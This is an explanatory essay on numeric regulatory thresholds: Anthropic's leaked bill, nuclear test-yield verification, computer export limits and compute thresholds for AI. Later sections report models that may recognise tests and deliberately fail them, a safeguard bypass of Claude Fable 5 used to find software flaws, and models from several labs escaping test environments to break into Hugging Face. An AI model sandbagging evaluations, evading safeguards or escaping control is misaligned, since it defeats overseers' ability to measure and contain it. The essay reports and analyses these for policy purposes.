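On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill with a numerical cutoff that was easy to understand. Anthropic had been showing the draft to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the central provision would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

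Within five days the number had spread widely. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, gave it in neutral terms. The Florida radio station NewsRadio WFLA was less neutral with *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026), and the harshest headline was probably Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. None of these headlines mentioned the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

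People understood the number better than the rule around it. The phrase "death threshold" leaves out serious injuries, which the threshold also counts. The threshold also covers harm that experts predict, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) explained, so the government could act before anyone died. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) gave the figure as "at least 50" people, whereas Politico had reported more than 50, and TechSpot used both versions in the same article.

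TechSpot's "free kills" joke was also unfair because, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, the threshold would not release companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But the joke had a serious point, because if a model were about to help someone kill 40 people and injure nobody else, the government could not use this power to block it unless the expected damage exceeded $1 billion.

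The figures came from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit when the government could stop a model. A minimum of 50 casualties looks reasonable for deciding which disasters a company has to write about, but callous as a limit on which ones the government may prevent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the complaints about the threshold were just as valid before. He says such thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. In earlier debates, opponents of regulation had described nightmare scenarios about what a lower threshold might catch. By October 2026, the public had seen real incidents, such as the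 breach at Hugging Face, and the balance of power had changed.

Anthropic had no good answer to why the number was 50. *Tell Congress*, a petition on the campaign site Civic Shout, acknowledged that the threshold referred to predicted harm, but still called the numbers arbitrary and asked how many people should have to die. Cimino replied that the draft had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Precedent had made the number convenient for drafting a bill, but it was a poor defence in public, and within days the company was open to changing the number.

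The threshold would also have been hard to apply because, unlike a count of days that have passed, the number of deaths a model will cause has to be forecast. The wording that Politico reported gives no minimum probability, so a model with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths might qualify, while one almost certain to cause 40 would not. Deciding whether a model has crossed this fixed number takes as much expert judgement as deciding whether it has reached a capability milestone.

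Specialists concentrated on other parts of the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, singled out the bill's rules for evaluators, its procedure for blocking a model and its effect on state law. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

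These provisions could matter more than the number. If evaluators concluded that a model might kill 100,000 people, the casualty threshold would no longer be an obstacle, but the court procedure still would be. Cutting the threshold from 50 to five would not remove that obstacle. Still, a headline about 50 deaths probably reached many people who would never have read an article about judicial deference, and some of them will have learned about the rest of the bill. The Civic Shout petition, for example, also covered the draft's limits on public access to safety records and on state AI laws. Anthropic's firmest promise was to rewrite the wording on state laws, a subject none of the angry headlines had mentioned.

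## Disputes over whether the line has been crossed

One attraction of a fixed number is that it leaves little to argue about when the quantity is easy to check. An inspector can verify a count of days from the dates, for example. Other quantities are harder to establish, and anyone who dislikes the result can dispute the measurement. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a nuclear testing limit that both countries accepted, but the measurements behind the accusation turned out to be biased.

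### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Foreign instruments could have monitored any of the three limits, so the Americans probably chose the highest because it interfered least with their weapons programme.

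Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed to excuse one or two slight, accidental breaches a year under what became known as the "whoops" clause.

Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, in two steps. Seismologists first averaged readings from many stations to get the explosion's magnitude. They then converted magnitude into yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

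magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The correction is necessary because some rock transmits seismic waves better than other rock. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, hot and possibly part-molten rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there than in Nevada. American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

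A small error in the correction causes a large error in the estimated yield because the scale is logarithmic. The values of A and B that the United States used were classified, but suppose that B was 0.75 and that explosions in Kazakhstan registered 0.3 units higher than identical ones in Nevada. A lawful 120-kiloton Soviet test would then look like 300 kilotons with no correction, and would still look like 190 kilotons with half the right correction.

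In 1976 the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well over the limit, and the Carter administration later protested in private. A scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The United States used roughly that correction. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such charges on a failure to account properly for the geology.

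The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. All the estimates were consistent with both countries obeying the limit. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later article is not independent support for it. But researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to excuse the Soviet Union, had also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

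### How often a lawful test looks unlawful

Even with the right correction, some lawful tests would have appeared to break the treaty. The US government described its estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", which meant that 95% of them would fall between half the true yield and twice the true yield. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is:

ln(2) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.354

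For a 120-kiloton test, the distance to the limit is ln(150 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.223, or 0.63 standard deviations, so the estimate will exceed 150 kilotons about 26% of the time. A country that carried out ten such tests would have a 95% chance of at least one apparent violation. More accurate estimates would lower the chance of a false alarm on one test to 14% if they were good to a factor of 1.5, and to 5% at a factor of 1.3.

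Officials also misstated what the uncertainty meant. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit, and the chance that two such tests would both escape notice was about one in 1,600. A government that wanted to cheat also couldn't choose the direction of the error, and its 300-kiloton test was as likely to look like 600 kilotons as 150.

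This reassurance applies only to random errors. A wrong correction for the test site shifts every estimate in the same direction, so a country that knew its tests always looked too small could exploit the error repeatedly. More readings of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Seismologists needed to calibrate the site by measuring explosions of known yield there. They could also reduce random error by combining independent methods. Three methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

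Critics of the treaty thought the uncertainty was too large to accept. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that it made the treaty basically unverifiable, and *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, judged that remote seismic estimates were not accurate enough for effective verification. The criticism was reasonable for the methods then in use, but how much accuracy is enough is partly a political question. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that officials had accepted a factor of two uncertainty in 1974. Once the Reagan administration had a new method said to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, it treated 1.3 as the acceptable level.

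### What changed in 1988 and 1990

The new method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. CORRTEX can also be inaccurate, since misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for an explosion near 150 kilotons.

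In 1988 the two governments tried out the methods together at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists watched in Nevada as CORRTEX measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The State Department insisted the test was within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had called unreliable, had put the yield at 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The Americans were probably right. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 would usually give a figure between 108 and 182, a range that includes the CORRTEX measurement.

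The treaty required each country to give the other the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only after ratification. Some senators refused to ratify because they distrusted the measurements, which stayed poor partly because the delay in ratification held up this exchange. The governments exchanged the data in June 1988. They also negotiated new protocols that allowed measurement at the test site, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, so almost no Soviet tests were left to measure under the new procedures.

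Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Whatever the motive, the number helped in one respect, because both governments agreed on what 150 kilotons meant and could design an experiment to improve the measurement. They could not have done this if the treaty had instead banned "militarily significant" tests.

### Checking a compute report

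A developer can measure its own training compute far more accurately than a foreign government can measure a bomb. The difficulty is that regulators depend on the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses what outsiders could use to check it:

| Possible check | What it shows | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Type of chip, number of chips and hours of use | Usable now | Misses developers' own data centres |
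| Software that recognises training jobs | Whether a customer is training AI, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests | Usable now with cooperative customers | Researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work |
| Electricity meters | Heavy, sustained use of power | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
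| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to spread | No working prototypes of a secure version |

Billing records are the most practical of these, but they give hours rather than operations. To convert hours into operations, an inspector has to assume how efficiently the chips ran. Clark estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' rated speed. At 30%, the same hours would amount to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, well under the American threshold, and at 50% they would amount to 1.25 × 10^26. The assumed speed affects the result much as the correction for Kazakhstan did, except that the developer knows the true value and could show an inspector its logs.

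A developer can also divide its work among suppliers. If it used 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three cloud companies, it would exceed the 10^26 threshold by 20%, but each company would see less than half the threshold amount. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers would help only if the companies or a regulator combined the records.

Counters on chips would avoid most of this guesswork. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to alter them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that it would be enough for inspectors to detect tampering, as international nuclear inspectors do, even if the hardware can't prevent it.

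Disputes over training compute have been rare so far, but this is weak evidence that the threshold works well. The United States could accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on nuclear tests because it had its own seismometers. Most AI regulators have no comparable way to measure training compute, so they have no independent figure to compare with the developer's. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving public bodies the power to verify it. The state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate what companies disclose.

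### What a capability test can miss

People can dispute both how a capability milestone was measured and what the measurement means. These disputes often start with how hard the testers tried. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), they spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none.

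This is meaningful evidence, but it cannot prove that no such trick exists. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by the public would produce about 100 successes. Real attempts are also not independent, because testers share ideas, and one new idea may work after thousands of variations on an old one have failed. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

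People also dispute whether a test result predicts harm. A seismologist may eventually learn the true yield of an explosion from the government that set it off, but AI evaluators usually have no such check. They can measure how well volunteers plan an attack, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but nobody can ethically carry out the plans to see how many would succeed. If a company says that a worrying score overstates the danger, or a critic says that a reassuring score understates it, there is usually no decisive result to settle the dispute.

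A newer problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested. In 2026, developers reported signs of this in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or may hide an ability. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 60% of attempts, but recognises 80% of its tests and deliberately fails those, its measured success rate will be 12%.

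Running the test another thousand times would make the 12% figure more precise but wouldn't remove the error, which is systematic, like the wrong correction for Kazakhstan. Evaluators can look for this error by making some tests much more realistic than others and comparing the results. A large gap would suggest that the model was responding to being tested, but a small gap would be harder to interpret, since the model might have recognised both kinds as tests.

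Training compute does not have this weakness, because a model cannot reduce the number of operations used to train it by behaving differently during an inspection. But the regulator then has to accept compute as a proxy, and people who argue that a particular model is harmless will dispute the rule instead of the measurement.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the outcome of a dispute often depends on which side has to prove its case. In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt". He said the United States could not yet do this, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Van der Vink and Paine object that he virtually treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt.

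The seismic example shows how much this choice matters. The table compares a lawful 120-kiloton test with an unlawful 200-kiloton test, assuming estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. In each row, the government suspects a violation unless the estimate is low enough.

| Who bears the burden? | When does the government suspect a violation? | Chance of suspecting the lawful test | Chance of suspecting the unlawful test |
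|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser | Estimate above 300 kilotons | 0.5% | 13% |
| Neither | Estimate above 150 kilotons | 26% | 79% |
| The accused | Estimate above 75 kilotons | 91% | 99.7% |

The legal limit is 150 kilotons in every row. If the accuser must show a clear violation, the 200-kiloton test is not found in violation seven times out of eight. If the accused must show clear compliance, nearly every lawful test of the size considered here also comes under suspicion. Changing the burden of proof can therefore affect a country as much as changing the limit.

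AI rules differ on who bears the burden of proof. The EU's AI Act puts it on any developer whose model exceeds its compute threshold, and Anthropic put it on itself when it decided how to protect Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have put it on the government.

There is a good argument for making developers show that a model is safe. They hold most of the evidence and can pay for more tests, so the burden gives them a reason to produce better tests. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, a company may benefit from not looking for danger. But developers need a standard they can meet. Nobody can prove that a model has no jailbreak, so requiring this would amount to banning all current models. It would be more reasonable to require specified tests and a stated margin, with stronger proof for a release that nobody can reverse than for one the company can withdraw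 within hours.

*Trust but Verify* describes the same difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Which mistake a government is more likely to make depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### The June 2026 withdrawal order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for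 every customer.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. He cited laws allowing controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

No published threshold explains the order. The compute thresholds in state law trigger reports and safety plans, not export licences. The closest federal rule was ECCN 4E091, an entry in the export regulations that the Biden administration had created for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. But Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that Commerce was not enforcing it. The rule also fitted poorly because customers abroad use such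 models over the internet while the weights stay on American servers.

A capability threshold was already being developed. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The 60-day deadline fell on 1 August, seven weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic.

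Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, by the company's account, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known.

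Anthropic did not deny that somebody had bypassed a safeguard, but it disputed what the bypass showed. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Comparing a model with others is a fair way to test such an accusation, and resembles the discovery that American nuclear tests also appeared to break the 150-kiloton limit. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the comparison.

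Anthropic warned that a government policy of treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It also said it supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that the process was set by statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Legal analysts mostly criticised how Commerce had acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that Commerce regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence, usually to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The article urged Commerce to say what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter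 to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also treated the order as a significant new use of export law. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

A government can publish the standard it applies and still keep the details of an attack secret. It might withhold those details because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. It may also have to act on an urgent threat before it can write a new rule. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a sharply critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

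On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on release standards, but he did not elaborate. Both models were fully available again on 1 July. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the models had become safer, the government had changed its mind about the jailbreak, or Anthropic's promises had been enough.

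Other developers also had to guess what the government would accept. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A developer can ask officials whether its model is above the classified threshold, but the public cannot check the answer. Commerce also reserved the right to require Anthropic to obtain a licence again "should circumstances change", without specifying which circumstances.

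## How fixed numbers age

A fixed number can go out of date in two ways as technology improves. It becomes over-inclusive if the quantity it measures gets cheap and common, and under-inclusive if people learn to do the same dangerous thing with less of that quantity. Both happened to American limits on computer exports, which the government raised five times in two and a half years.

### Computers measured in MTOPS

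During the Cold War, the United States restricted sales of fast computers to its rivals because such machines could help them design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1991, regulators rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated the rating from a machine's design instead of by running a program on it. A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of one.

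In the early 1990s a computer with a rating of 195 MTOPS was legally a supercomputer. By 1994 the figure was 1,500. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four groups with different limits. For the group that included China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence to sell any computer above these ratings:

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
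|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years, and ordinary products still caught up with it. Congress also required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and gave itself 180 days to review any increase in that figure. During one such review period in 1999, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls.

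Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had explained the underlying problem in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study the government used when it set the 1995 limits. They reasoned that an export limit makes sense only if it is above the performance of computers sold too widely for any government to control, and below the performance that important military work requires. The lower bound rises every year as the market grows, while the upper bound does not, because a given weapons calculation needs no more computing than before. Once the lower bound passes the upper bound, no limit can prevent a rival from doing that calculation.

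In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. It found that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, and that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking many weaker ones. At the 28,000 MTOPS limit then in force, a buyer could match a restricted computer by linking 14 machines of 2,000 MTOPS each, without needing a licence for any of them. In practice the buyer would need somewhat more machines, because linked machines lose time communicating.

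In 2002 the auditors found that President Bush's justification for raising the limit to 190,000 had not fully addressed the questions Congress had asked, including how foreign militaries might use such computers. It was easier for the government to show that a limit had become inconvenient for exporters than to show what would happen if the limit moved.

In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors (a specialised type common in supercomputers) and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, which a non-vector machine reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second (2.5 × 0.3) and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The new measure reflected differences between machines better than MTOPS had, but its limit still became outdated. By 2018 the limit was 29,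 almost 39 times the original.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

Companies also know from a published number exactly what they may sell. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

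Nvidia's A100 met both the processing power and connection speed thresholds. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to sell and gave buyers most of what they wanted.

A year later the government dropped the connection test and added new limits on processing, including one at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 2,368. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model answers questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, then changed that policy within months.

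Chinese companies did get a weaker chip for training, so the H20 is not clear proof that the limit failed. But the limit measured one kind of performance while chip use was shifting towards another. Nvidia could also study the published rule before designing its product, so the government had to set the limit without knowing what that product would be.

### A limit of zero

Even a limit of zero can become stricter as detection methods improve. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, says that no food additive is safe in any amount if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1950s chemists could usually detect traces at parts per million, so in practice the clause excluded only amounts large enough for them to find. By the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less, so the same clause covered amounts at least a thousand times smaller.

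In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered two dyes that the Food and Drug Administration had approved although they caused cancer in animals. The agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk at one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The court ruled that the colour-additive version of the Delaney Clause allowed no exception, however small the risk. In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for them instead, but the clause still applies to other additives.

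Here a better instrument had made the rule stricter without any vote, although the thing regulated had not changed, and legislators took decades to respond. Most people would accept a risk of one in 19 billion, but while the clause lasted it had an advantage for the agency, because no manufacturer could argue about how much cancer was acceptable.

### The arithmetic of efficiency

A threshold set in training compute ages mainly because developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. They improve the design of models, choose better data and waste less of the training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months.

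If *h* is the halving time in months, the compute needed after *t* months is:

compute needed = original compute × (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

After two years at the central estimate, compute has halved three times, so a capability that took 10^26 operations takes an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10^25. At the prices Clark used in 2024, the cost falls from $104 million to about $13 million, even if chips get no cheaper. The result depends heavily on the halving time:

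| Time since a capability took 10^26 | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

Later work mostly supports a rate at least this fast for the largest models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined scores from many tests into one scale, found somewhat faster progress than earlier estimates but was broadly consistent with them. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy treats a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as normal, which means efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months.

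However, the rate may differ between models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations separately and found that much of the past gain came from changes that help more at larger scales. It also found that progress for small models had been far slower than assumed. If that pattern continues, the arithmetic is more accurate for a threshold of 10^26 than for the 10^23 threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models.

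Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could help someone build a weapon. The compute needed for a dangerous ability might fall more slowly than the compute needed for general performance, or it might fall faster, for instance if a developer trains a small model on exactly the right data.

President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, 38 months ago. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, performance that would have required 10^26 operations then requires only about 3.7 × 10^24 now. To keep the threshold at the same level of performance, a regulator would have had to cut it by about 96%.

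That does not prove that the threshold should have fallen so far. Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2023, so the number was a guess about where danger might begin. If models at that level turned out to be fairly harmless, a regulator could reasonably let the threshold correspond to more capable models. Companies and governments also use better models for defense, so an ability that was dangerous in 2023 may be less dangerous once developers have used similar models to fix flaws in their software. But a legislature that leaves the number alone makes this choice by default, without checking whether models at that level were harmless or whether defenses have improved.

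### How many models will pass

Efficiency gains lower the compute needed for a given ability, while growing budgets push more models over the same threshold. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that the threshold was meant for a handful of systems.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They also expected the number of new models above these thresholds to rise each year.

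These forecasts may be too high. Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, so the total would have to grow about tenfold to reach 30 in 2027. Secrecy probably explains some of the shortfall, but the forecasts also depend on developers continuing to use much more compute for each training run. If developers improve their models mainly through efficiency, fewer models will cross the threshold than the forecasters expected, and more of the powerful ones will stay below it.

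Having many models above the threshold is also less of a problem if the same few companies train them, because a developer that already has a safety framework and a compliance team can handle its tenth model more cheaply than its first. Over-inclusion does the most damage when it covers companies that have never had to comply before.

### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. Developers can improve a model with better data, or by having it use tools and reason in steps, and these methods add little to its total training compute. She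 also pointed out that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones.

Two openly available models illustrate her point. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the standard formula. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released seven months later, has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.2 × 10^23 operations. With about a fifth of the compute, it outscored Falcon on common tests of mathematics and coding. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered Falcon but not the newer model.

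Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this because they want to use compute only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues described it as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", and would base later decisions on evaluations and evidence about how people use a model.

The reply works well against over-inclusion but badly against under-inclusion. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 selects 12 models, including six of the dangerous ones. Evaluators can clear the six harmless models with little effort, but they will never examine the four dangerous models below the threshold. If a threshold of 10^25 selects 50 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, evaluators have 41 harmless models to clear but miss only one dangerous model.

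So anyone who defends compute as a first filter has a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. American state laws have the light duties, but their threshold started above every existing model. Hooker's examples also came from well below the frontier. In 2024 her critics could still answer that the most capable models used the most compute, so a threshold near the top would cover the models that mattered most, but that argument became harder to make in 2026.

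### The hack that California's law did not reach

In late July 2026, two OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that California's law did not require the companies to report any of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily.

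Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the models involved were trained with less than 10^26 operations, they would not be frontier models under California's law, and its duty to report incidents would not apply to them.

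But another explanation, unrelated to compute, is that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to California officials (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control over a model, for example, counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a company's computers normally causes neither. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have changed what counts as a reportable incident.

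In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fill the gap in what counts as an incident, but the law would still not cover models below the compute threshold.

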